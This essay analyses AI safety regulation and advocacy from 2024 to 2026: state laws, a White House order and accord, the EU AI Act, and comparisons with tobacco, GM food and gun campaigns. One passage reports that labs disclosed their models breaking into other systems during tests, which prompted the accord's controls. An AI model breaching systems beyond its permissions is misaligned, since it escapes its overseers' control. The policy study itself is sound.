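New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, a few months before Newsom signed SB 53. When he signed it, San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* suggested that New York's bill might have withstood heavy lobbying better. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that weakened the bill and brought it close to California's law, and she signed it that December. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

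Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires developers above the same revenue threshold to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has such a rule. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

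OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups complained about liability, unclear standards and the effect on open-source developers. A company that already has to publish a safety plan in California and New York pays less to have it checked than a company that has no plan, which may be why two large developers could accept a requirement in Illinois that lobbyists had fought in California. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers put the three states' combined share of the American AI market at about 40%. That is large enough for many companies to follow the strictest of the three laws everywhere.

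All three states had Democratic governors and legislatures, which fits the idea that allies in office matter. But the Illinois votes were nearly unanimous, so Republicans there evidently did not treat AI audits as a partisan issue.

### The White House and voluntary commitments

An executive order needs only the president's signature, so campaigners without allies in the White House have few other people to persuade, and the outcome depends heavily on arguments among the president's advisers. In late May 2026, Trump postponed a draft order on testing AI models after the White House had invited executives to the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)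 reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at cyberattack and defence to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to share those models with the government. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says it should not be read as creating a mandatory licence. A critic of the order wrote in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* that it was still a fairly major win for officials who cared about safety, and a loss for Sacks. The critic thought it was preparing the ground for a licensing system.

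Within days, the government showed that it could intervene without a licensing law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as licensing in all but name. The Center for American Progress reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The state can now delay a dangerous model, as advocates had long wanted, but without seeing the rules, advocates cannot tell whether officials are applying them to the risks that concern advocates.

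On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, including safeguards against the model breaking into other systems; a company team that checks those controls; an outside auditor; and a committee of independent directors. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

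The companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company should form its safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Illinois's first audits will come a year later, but a company that skips one there can expect a fine.

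### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, support in Parliament can achieve little when the government disagrees. Far more British lawmakers back ControlAI's campaign than have signed anything similar in Washington. But a British government with a majority controls most of what Parliament votes on, and an MP's own bill rarely becomes law without its help. In California, by contrast, a single senator was able to get two bills to the governor's desk over the objections of the state's richest companies. The King's Speech of July 2024 promised to look for suitable legislation on the most powerful AI models, but ministers had published no such bill by the end of 2025. Few bodies can block a law in Britain, which should make legislating easier, but the government is one of them, and ministers have since rejected a superintelligence ban.

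The EU passed the strictest of these laws, even though passing a law there looks much harder, since the European Commission has to propose it and then both the Parliament and a large majority of national governments must agree to it. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test for and reduce serious risks, and the code of practice that helps them comply lists loss of human control among those risks. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT and before any of the protest groups existed, so these campaigners joined a process that was already under way, which was much easier than starting one.

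In late 2023, before the EU's AI Act passed, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace its binding rules for general-purpose models with self-regulation. Opposition continued after it passed. In July 2025 more than 40 European executives asked for a two-year pause, and Meta refused to sign the code of practice. That November the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, but left the rules for the largest models on schedule. Amenta and colleagues treat putting a law into effect as a separate stage with its own fights, and the Act has now reached that stage.

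### Cost, incidents or advocates?

The table below scores party support on the scale adapted from Kolb, where 2 means a major party gives partial or conditional support and 3 means it gives full support.

| Decision | What safety campaigners needed | Party support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | A new law | 2 | Vetoed |
| Federal moratorium, 2025 | To block a measure | 3 | Senate removed it |
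| SB 53, 2025 | A new law | 3 | Signed |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | A new law | 2 | Signed in a weaker form |
| SB 315, 2026 | A new law | 3 | Signed |
| Binding federal rules, 2026 | A new law | 2 | Not passed |

The scores fit the results perfectly, which is grounds for suspicion, because it is easy to give a bill a 2 after it has failed. A more serious problem is that SB 53 earned its 3 partly because its demands were smaller, so the score measures the size of the demands as well as how favorable the setting was. A campaign can improve its political opportunities by reducing its demands, and the theory does not distinguish that from a real opening.

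The simplest alternative explanation is that weak bills pass because they cost companies little. This fits California well, and also New York, where the governor cut the fines before she signed. Illinois is harder to explain, because its bill requires audits, which California's legislators had removed from theirs to calm opponents, and it passed with only five votes against. The cost explanation could still hold if audits had become cheaper for companies by then, or if a uniform standard was worth the expense to them, but neither was obvious before the vote.

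Incidents explain the White House accord much better than they explain the state laws. The accord's clause about models breaking into other systems followed disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had done so during tests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls self-regulation Washington's response to the worst run of safety failures so far. But most of those disclosures came after Illinois legislators had voted in May 2026, and nothing comparable happened in the year between California's two bills. The June order seems to be a reaction to the models' cybersecurity capabilities more than to any accident. Incidents also did not determine how officials responded. An administration that disliked regulation answered with a pledge, and one more sympathetic to regulation might well have gone further.

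Advocates' strongest claim to have influenced AI law is in California. Groups such as Encode helped write SB 1047, the bill's veto led to a working group, and that group's report shaped SB 53. Lawfare also attributes SB 53's success partly to SB 1047's defeat. This is the kind of evidence Amenta and colleagues ask for, because it ties a campaign to the content of a law. But trade groups were also involved, and the Assembly's records show influence against the advocates as well as for them. Its amendments added working group recommendations at one stage and removed audits at another.

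There is little evidence that campaigners caused any part of the accord. They had been demanding outside audits for years, which may have made audits an obvious promise, but nobody has published documents showing that White House officials had the campaigners in mind.

### Wins, and suspicions of co-optation

Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, welcomed SB 53 as proof that a state can lead on AI safety without stifling progress. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had sponsored the stronger bill, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #63* that SB 53 would be the first significant AI legislation of its kind if Newsom signed it. Critics thought SB 53's sponsors had given away too much. KQED described the law in a headline as tailored to the industry's tastes, and IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* noted that Anthropic had endorsed standards it said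 it already followed.

According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, a practical weakness of SB 53 is that the state would probably learn that a company had broken its own safety plan only if an employee came forward. The article added that the bill might help in the long term because a court can use companies' published safety policies to decide what reasonable care looks like, even though SB 53 itself creates no liability.

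SB 53 brought some new advantages, so it is not quite co-optation in Gamson's sense. It gave whistleblowers new protections and lets outsiders read plans that companies might otherwise have kept private. It may also have made the next law easier to pass, since Illinois built on it and added the audits. The charge of co-optation would be stronger if campaigners had accepted SB 53 and stopped there.

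The accord does not fit either, because no campaign group signed it. Officials therefore gave the challengers no recognition that could have placated them. If the audits turn out to be real, the accord would be what Gamson calls preemption, meaning concessions without recognition. Sacks presented the accord as companies accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only a start.

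PauseAI and Stop AI have gained less than Encode, because a company can comply with all three state laws and the accord while training a more powerful model each year. Whether the laws become a first step toward stricter limits or a substitute for them depends on how state legislators respond to the next serious incident, and on whether any override by Congress leaves them the power to act.

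## Industry as opponent: when companies give way

OpenAI opposed a California bill requiring yearly audits in 2024 but supported one in Illinois in 2026. Companies often fight a demand for years and then stop, sometimes without their leaders changing their minds. The political scientist Joseph Luders built a model to predict when companies give way.

### Two costs and four kinds of target

Luders studied why some businesses and officials gave in to protesters during the American civil rights movement while others held out. Turner and De Fazio summarise his answer in *Vacillators or Resisters?*. A target weighs the cost of conceding against the cost of continued disruption, and generally gives way when disruption costs more. Treating each cost as low or high produces four kinds of target.

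| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out firmly |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: grants the demand | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

Sidney Smyer, a property magnate in Birmingham, Alabama, behaved like an accommodator. In 1963 he led the local elite's push for integration while black residents were boycotting the city's shops. The campaigners had convinced him only that segregation had become too expensive. "I'm still a segregationist," he said that May, according to ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*.

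Turner and De Fazio tested the model on Northern Ireland in 1968, where civil rights marchers wanted fair access to public housing and equal votes in local elections. Television pictures of police beating marchers in Derry brought pressure from London, while loyalist voters opposed any concession. The model predicts that a government under strong pressure both to concede and to refuse will vacillate, and the prime minister, Terence O'Neill, did. His reform plan promised fairer housing and an ombudsman but did not grant equal votes. The plan also split the movement, with moderates calling a truce while a student group planned another march.

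William Craig, the home affairs minister, faced the same two pressures and resisted. He lost his job over it and went on opposing the movement for years. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model needs to count emotional and ideological costs too. That would make it more realistic but much harder to test, because a researcher could explain any surprising resistance by saying that the target must have cared deeply. The model is most reliable when the costs are mainly financial and someone has estimated them in advance. An executive who thinks he is building the most important technology in history may resist as Craig did rather than give way as Smyer did.

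### The same sum for a data centre and a training halt

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose neighbours have appealed against a data centre's permit, and each month of delay costs the developer $8 million in interest and idle contractors. The neighbours will drop the appeal if the developer pays $40 million for a new substation and quieter cooling. If the appeal lasts more than five months, the developer would have saved money by giving way at the start.

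The developer doesn't know how long the appeal will last. If it thinks the neighbours are equally likely to give up after two months or last for twelve, it should expect seven months of delay, costing $56 million, and it should settle. If it thinks the chance of a twelve-month fight is only one in four, it should expect four and a half months of delay, costing $36 million, and it should fight. So if the neighbours hire a lawyer for the year and the developer hears about it, they could win their concession without raising the monthly cost of delay.

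Suppose protesters ask an AI laboratory to stop frontier training for a year, and their campaign costs it $8 million a month. Stopping would cost the laboratory $6 billion, including $5 billion in business lost to rivals that kept going. If a law stopped the rivals too, the halt would cost it only $1 billion.

| Demand (invented figures) | Concession cost | Disruption cost per month | Time until giving way is cheaper |
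|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre pays for a substation and quieter cooling | $40 million | $8 million | 5 months |
| Laboratory halts training alone for a year | $6 billion | $8 million | 750 months |
| Laboratory halts for a year and its rivals must too | $1 billion | $8 million | 125 months |

A campaign that makes the developer give way in six months would need more than sixty years to do the same to the laboratory. For a unilateral halt to be worthwhile for the laboratory within a year, campaigners would have to cost it $500 million a month, which no protest outside an office does. These figures are invented, but even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, protest alone still couldn't bring about a halt.

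The last row shows why a company might sincerely support a rule for everyone while refusing to stop on its own. It also suggests that campaigners could win without causing more disruption if they design the demand so that a company loses less by giving way.

### Boycotts work through the press

Boycotts are the usual way to impose costs on a company that sells to the public. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, notes that, according to earlier studies, at least a quarter of prominent American boycotts win some concession. They seldom do so by cutting sales. CorpComms Magazine's *It's time to talk to the activists* (2021) reports King's finding that consumers rarely change what they buy, even when they publicly support a boycott. In his earlier work, a company was most likely to give way when the national press covered the boycott heavily, especially if the company's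 reputation had recently declined.

King's 2011 study of American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 examined two kinds of harm to the target. It measured market disruption by the fall in the target's share price, and mediated disruption by the amount of national press coverage. Formal organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity supporters brought more coverage but had no effect on the share price. The initial fall depended more on the target's characteristics. Large companies were vulnerable to both kinds of harm, while spare resources helped protect a company's share price. A good reputation also protected the share price at first, but it attracted reporters, and continued coverage then led to further falls.

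The concessions in these studies can be small. In 2001 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that he said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would raise its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35%. After a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television programmes the group considered indecent, the company ran newspaper advertisements defending its support of traditional values. Neither company had to change its main products. The success rate of one in four also covers only boycotts prominent enough to study, and Brayden King has wondered whether boycotts are losing force. He told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that with so many competing for attention, companies might do better to "wait it out".

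OpenAI fits King's description of a vulnerable target quite well, since it is large, famous and constantly in the news. In February 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly over political donations by the company's president, Greg Brockman. Late that month, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. Customers switching from ChatGPT to Claude could please campaigners who want OpenAI to behave more like Anthropic, but it doesn't help those who want both companies to stop training larger models.

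### Why the supermarkets dropped GM food

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops faced a similar difficulty, because the seed companies did not sell to shoppers. They succeeded anyway, and Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, attributes much of their success to the way the industry was organised. She argues that scholars had paid close attention to the political setting but little to industry structures, meaning the economic, organisational and cultural features of an industry that help or hinder a movement trying to change what companies do.

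Seed companies reached the public through food manufacturers and supermarkets. Just Food reported that Tesco, Unilever and Nestlé all announced in a single week in spring 1999 that they would phase out GM ingredients. Tesco had learned from a survey that more than a quarter of its customers wanted no GM ingredients in their food, and that the share was rising. That was a minority, but a supermarket has a lot to lose if a quarter of its customers can get what they want from a nearby competitor.

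Companies also lost fairly little by giving way. According to Marketing Week's *Unilever bows to pressure to axe GM foods* (1999), Unilever's British businesses planned to go back to traditional soya where they could and to use other non-GM ingredients. The company attributed the decision to "growing confusion" among consumers, so it conceded without admitting that the campaigners were right. In Luders's terms, the food companies were accommodators, and once most of them had given way, the rest could conform. Halweil's *Food giants back off selling bio-engineered products* lists Sainsbury, Safeway, Carrefour and Migros among the chains that made similar pledges.

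By 2003 British shops' opposition to GM food had become an obstacle that the government could not easily remove. Townsend (2003) reported in the *Observer* that the British Retail Consortium, which represented 90% of high-street shops, had told Tony Blair that its members would not stock GM food even if he persuaded the public to accept it. The pressure on shops also affected seed companies. In *Fighting for the Future of Food*, Schurman and Munro describe how some of the world's largest firms cut their investment in agriculture, narrowed it to a few crops or sold their agricultural divisions.

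Protest can also change a company's internal decisions without reducing its sales. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug firms, found that the movement against biotechnology weakened the technology's champions within the companies and divided company leaders. Managers came to see investment in Germany as more uncertain, and some firms shifted money away from domestic projects. How much they shifted depended on how each firm made decisions.

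*Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* argues that unusual circumstances let European campaigners hold off the European Commission for a time, and that changes in world farm markets would make this harder to repeat. Halweil mentions public distrust of food safety measures. The timing was unusual, since British ministers had admitted only three years earlier that mad cow disease had probably killed people. If that distrust explains much of the campaign's success, another movement could copy the tactics exactly and fail.

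AI also has intermediaries, such as banks, hospitals and software firms, which buy models and sell services built on them. Sentience Institute concluded from the case of GM food that advocacy affects a technology more when buyers can pressure sellers than when the reverse is true. A group of large buyers could refuse any model that lacked an outside audit, and they would lose little by refusing one if several laboratories sold similar models.

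Persuading buyers to refuse powerful models altogether would be much harder. Ordinary soya did the same job as GM soya, and shoppers saw no benefit from the GM kind. Older AI models usually perform worse than newer ones, so a bank that kept using an older model might lose business to competitors that upgraded. Customers also cannot refuse a model that a laboratory keeps for its own use, as some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed doing.

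### Tobacco: fifty years of not giving way

The tobacco industry held out much longer than the food companies did, because a concession to campaigners meant selling fewer cigarettes. Its main defence was to cast doubt on the science, since it could prolong the argument without having to win it. In 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the manufacturers published a statement in hundreds of newspapers that disputed the evidence and promised to pay for research. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo.

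The US Surgeon General concluded in January 1964 that smoking was dangerous enough to justify action. According to *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change* (Nathanson, 1999), the Federal Trade Commission proposed warning labels within a week, and several state legislatures moved to require them. The next year Congress passed a law that required a milder label than campaigners wanted and barred the states from demanding anything stronger. Most observers counted this as a victory for the industry. But the law also required an annual report on smoking and health, and these reports kept the subject in the news for decades.

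Mass campaigning against smoking began with people who objected to breathing other people's smoke. In 1971 Clara Gouin, whose father had died of lung cancer, invited friends to her living room in Maryland and founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution (GASP). The local lung association lent it a mimeograph machine and, more importantly, a mailing list. Gouin's budget never rose above $10,000 a year, but by 1974 her newsletter listed 56 American chapters. The chapters first campaigned for smoke-free meeting rooms and doctors' offices, then for legislation.

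In California, anti-smoking campaigners narrowly lost statewide votes in 1978 and 1980 but won in Berkeley and Los Altos. They concluded that the tobacco industry was strong at the state level but weak locally, so they concentrated on towns. By 1993, more than 500 American communities had some kind of smoking rule. The industry responded by asking state legislatures to bar towns from making such rules. AI companies have sought that kind of preemption from Congress.

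Luders's two costs fit this stage well. One town's restaurant rule cost the manufacturers so little that it was hardly worth sending a lobbyist. Fighting hundreds of these rules separately would have been expensive, but preemption let the industry fight once. The rules did hurt the companies by making smoking inconvenient and a little shameful. Between 1974 and 1987, the share of Americans who believed smoke harmed non-smokers rose from 46% to 81%.

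By the 1990s the tobacco industry was losing allies. Manufacturers were importing more tobacco, which angered American growers. The South was electing more Republicans, so it lost committee chairs in a Congress that Democrats had mostly controlled. In 1994 company papers dating back to the early 1950s became public and showed that the manufacturers had known cigarettes were harmful and addictive.

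In 1994 Mississippi sued the cigarette manufacturers for the cost of treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Juries had usually sided with the companies against individual smokers because the smokers had chosen to smoke, but that reasoning did not apply to a state. Other states followed, and in 1996 Liggett, the smallest of the major manufacturers, broke with the rest of the industry and settled with several of them.

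A national deal then needed Congress's approval and divided the campaigners. Some thought it was the best they could get, and others called it a sellout. Congress defeated a strong tobacco bill in June 1998, and in November the four largest manufacturers settled with 46 states instead. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to stop advertising with cartoons and billboards, and to close the research body they had used to spread doubt.

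The settlement was less of a victory than one might expect from the sum. The companies recovered much of the money by raising cigarette prices, although higher prices also made people smoke less. States came to rely on payments that would shrink if the industry shrank. Nathanson, writing within months of the deal, thought the manufacturers had got better terms than they might have expected, and that the year's events could be a sign of either their weakness or their lasting influence.

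The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it lacked the authority. Congress granted that authority in 2009 with the support of Philip Morris, which sold about half of America's cigarettes. Its main competitors opposed the law, arguing that its advertising limits would lock in Philip Morris's lead by making it harder for smaller brands to win customers. The law also forbade the FDA to ban cigarettes or require the removal of all their nicotine. Health campaigners got a regulator with real powers by dealing with the company that stood to lose least by conceding, on terms that protected its business.

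### Smoking compared with guns

Nathanson compared the campaign against smoking with the campaign for gun control to find out why the first did so well. Both began around 1970, took on rich and well-connected opponents, and targeted a product that millions of Americans enjoyed. By the mid-1990s, smoking had fallen sharply and smokers had lost social standing. Gun ownership had hardly changed, although Congress had passed two significant gun laws.

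Nathanson found three differences between the campaigns against smoking and for gun control. The public believed that smoking was dangerous, while 41% of Americans in a 1996 survey thought that a gun made a home safer. The smoking campaign drew in varied organisations, from GASP's volunteers to the cautious and respectable American Cancer Society, whereas the main gun control groups competed for money and sometimes refused to share mailing lists. Political openings also came as the tobacco industry was losing its allies.

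The gun control and tobacco control movements also faced different opponents. The National Rifle Association has a large, loyal membership that will write to Congress when asked. Smokers' rights groups were obvious fronts for the tobacco companies, and few people took them seriously. A speaker on a podcast from Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy said that gun owners already meet at ranges and gun shows, where political messages spread easily, while smokers had no equivalent.

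Gun control campaigners gained most when their opponent made mistakes. In the 1980s the National Rifle Association opposed limits on bullets that could pierce police body armour and lost the support of most national police organisations. Activists credited the police with a principal role in passing the Brady Act of 1993, which required background checks on handgun buyers. Public outrage after shootings helped less than one might expect. The first federal gun law passed after the 1981 attempt on President Reagan's life loosened the rules.

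Nathanson acknowledges most of the limits of her comparison. She judged each movement by its own goals, which favours the smoking campaign because its activists agreed on theirs. She also admits that people tend to recognise that an industry is vulnerable only after it has lost, so her third condition is hard to use for prediction. With only two cases, another difference between guns and cigarettes might explain the result.

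Judging by Nathanson's evidence, the AI industry looks more like tobacco than guns. It has money and allies but no mass membership, and people who use chatbots every day rarely see that as part of their identity. That could change. Nathanson cites the argument that a lasting countermovement forms when opponents can present a dispute as part of a larger clash of values, and the race with China might provide one. AI companies also sell something their users find helpful, whereas by the 1990s even many smokers would not have said that about cigarettes.

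### What AI money bought in the 2026 elections

The AI industry lacks members, so it has relied on money. In 2024 OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $24 million. OpenAI's total was more than eight times what PauseAI spends in an average year.

Election spending soon far exceeded those sums. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on an election as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle. The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors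 include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic.

According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, the larger network's donors wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. The chief target was Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In the June Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, puts their combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent in all the primaries.

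Bores lost the primary. If other legislators conclude that sponsoring an AI bill invites an $8 million attack, Leading the Future's spending was effective, because politicians will expect to lose more by siding with safety campaigners. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, and the side that wanted stricter rules spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped to raise AI as an issue. One primary isn't enough evidence to tell whether either network changed many votes.

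Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by the autumn, AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. By late October, only about 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

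Win rates are a poor guide to what such money achieves. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency super PACs spread small sums among candidates who were certain to win, then advertised a success rate of about 92%. The main crypto network won 10 of its 18 competitive races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts crypto and AI super PACs together and finds that their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, at a cost of $74.7 million.

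The election went badly for groups backing Republicans, whatever their issue. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but some of its own candidates also lost. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million, and a legislator who watched Bores lose knows that the network can spend it in the next primary.

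### Data centres, where delay is expensive

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and the data centres lost all but one (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Mahoney (2026) describes anger over electricity bills and pollution, and a years-long fight by black environmental organisers, in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Betz (2026) adds worries about land use and local control in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*.

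The issue also reached statewide races. According to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Texas's senator-elect, James Talarico, had called for ending a sales tax exemption for data centres that could cost the state $3.3 billion. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks voters' anger helped shape several key races. But 40 wins out of 41 probably overstates national feeling, since people are most likely to force a vote where opposition is already strong.

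Local opposition had been costing developers money well before the elections. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 142 groups in 24 states that were fighting data centres between May 2024 and March 2025. It estimated that in that period opponents helped to block $18 billion worth of projects and delay another $46 billion. It put the combined figure for the following three months at $98 billion. These sums are the announced value of the projects, not the developers' losses, since a delayed project can still open and a developer turned away by one county can often build in another.

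Even so, Luders's model gives campaigners their best odds in these disputes. A developer has borrowed money and booked contractors, so delay costs it money immediately, and the neighbours often want something it can afford. The early smoking rules followed a similar pattern, and there too the industry was relatively weak in small towns. Most of these fights will therefore end as the invented example did, with a substation, quieter cooling and a working data centre. Residents who wanted lower bills may be satisfied, but campaigners who wanted less computing power for frontier training will have gained only months of delay, unless so many places refuse that developers run out of good sites.

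### Attorneys general against OpenAI

State lawsuits did more than any boycott to make the tobacco companies give way, and OpenAI now faces state lawsuits too. Eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI faces more than a dozen private suits as well. The company says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

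These suits share some of the features that made the tobacco cases dangerous to the industry. States have more money and patience than a bereaved family, and a court can make a company hand over internal documents. If OpenAI's documents showed that staff had warned of these harms and managers had ignored them, the company's position would weaken quickly, as the tobacco companies' did after 1994. Nothing comparable has come out so far.

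The comparison fails on the remedy. The attorneys general object to how a product treats its users, and OpenAI could meet most of their complaints with age checks, better handling of people in crisis, and a large payment. It would then be an accommodator on child safety without having changed its training plans. AI risk advocates might still benefit indirectly if the documents showed how the company weighs safety against speed, since a judge or legislator could reasonably ask whether it handles larger dangers the same way.

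### Executives who say they want to slow down

Some AI executives ask for limits, whereas tobacco companies never asked to be made to sell fewer cigarettes. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has called for a slowdown, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). American law forbids rivals to agree to restrict output, but it generally protects companies that ask the government for a rule, even one that would help them. To win, the subscribers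 would presumably have to show that the executives had a deal and weren't merely voicing similar opinions.

Whatever its merits, the suit makes private agreements between laboratories riskier and gives a company that doesn't want to slow down a respectable reason not to discuss doing so. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

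These executives may be allies of the campaigners and also want rules that suit them. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that American bans on Sunday alcohol sales drew support from both Baptists, who thought drinking on Sunday was wrong, and bootleggers, who liked having no legal competition that day. The two groups didn't need to share a motive to support the same law. In 2009 Philip Morris supported tobacco regulation out of self-interest, as the bootleggers had supported the Sunday bans, and the FDA still got its powers.

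On a training halt, a sincere executive and a calculating one would both say publicly that they want everyone to slow down and can't do it alone. To tell them apart, campaigners need to look at what each company has given up for its position. Anthropic has funded candidates who want stricter rules, and it gave cautious support to California's SB 1047, which would have imposed burdens on it. But it has also endorsed a law whose standards it said it already met, and it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. OpenAI's chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, while its president helped fund the network that attacked Alex Bores.

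A company would give stronger evidence by letting in outside inspectors before its rivals had to, or by backing a limit just below the size of its own next model. Amodei could also ask Congress for a slowdown that binds everyone, which would avoid the antitrust problem. Campaigners will struggle to check whether a company's lobbyists are pressing for what its chief executive says he wants, because federal lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but not which side it took. The legislators and staff who met the lobbyists do know.

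## Public concern: salience, framing and focusing events

Legislators can check lobbyists' claims against what voters want. In 2026 most Americans wanted the government to do more about AI, but only about one in a hundred voters in contested districts named AI as their top priority for Congress. Politicians can usually ignore an opinion that few people vote on, so campaigners need voters to treat AI as a priority as well as agree with them.

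### What Americans think about AI, and how much it matters to them

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted in February and March. Asked whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65% said "too little", including 53% of Republicans.

In late September, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% thought it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under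 human control. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so worried voters in that group had no obvious party to support on the issue.

The results look very different when pollsters ask people to choose between AI and other issues. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), a May survey of 1,500 likely voters in contested congressional districts, 1% chose AI as the most important issue for Congress to make a top priority, while 15% chose government corruption. In a district where 250,000 people vote, 1% is 2,500 people, most of whom would probably have backed the same party anyway.

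In October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote, and 35% included AI. That is far more than 1%, but respondents could name several issues, and 85% named the economy (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). Neither pollster asked whether anyone would switch candidates over AI, which is what a politician most needs to know.

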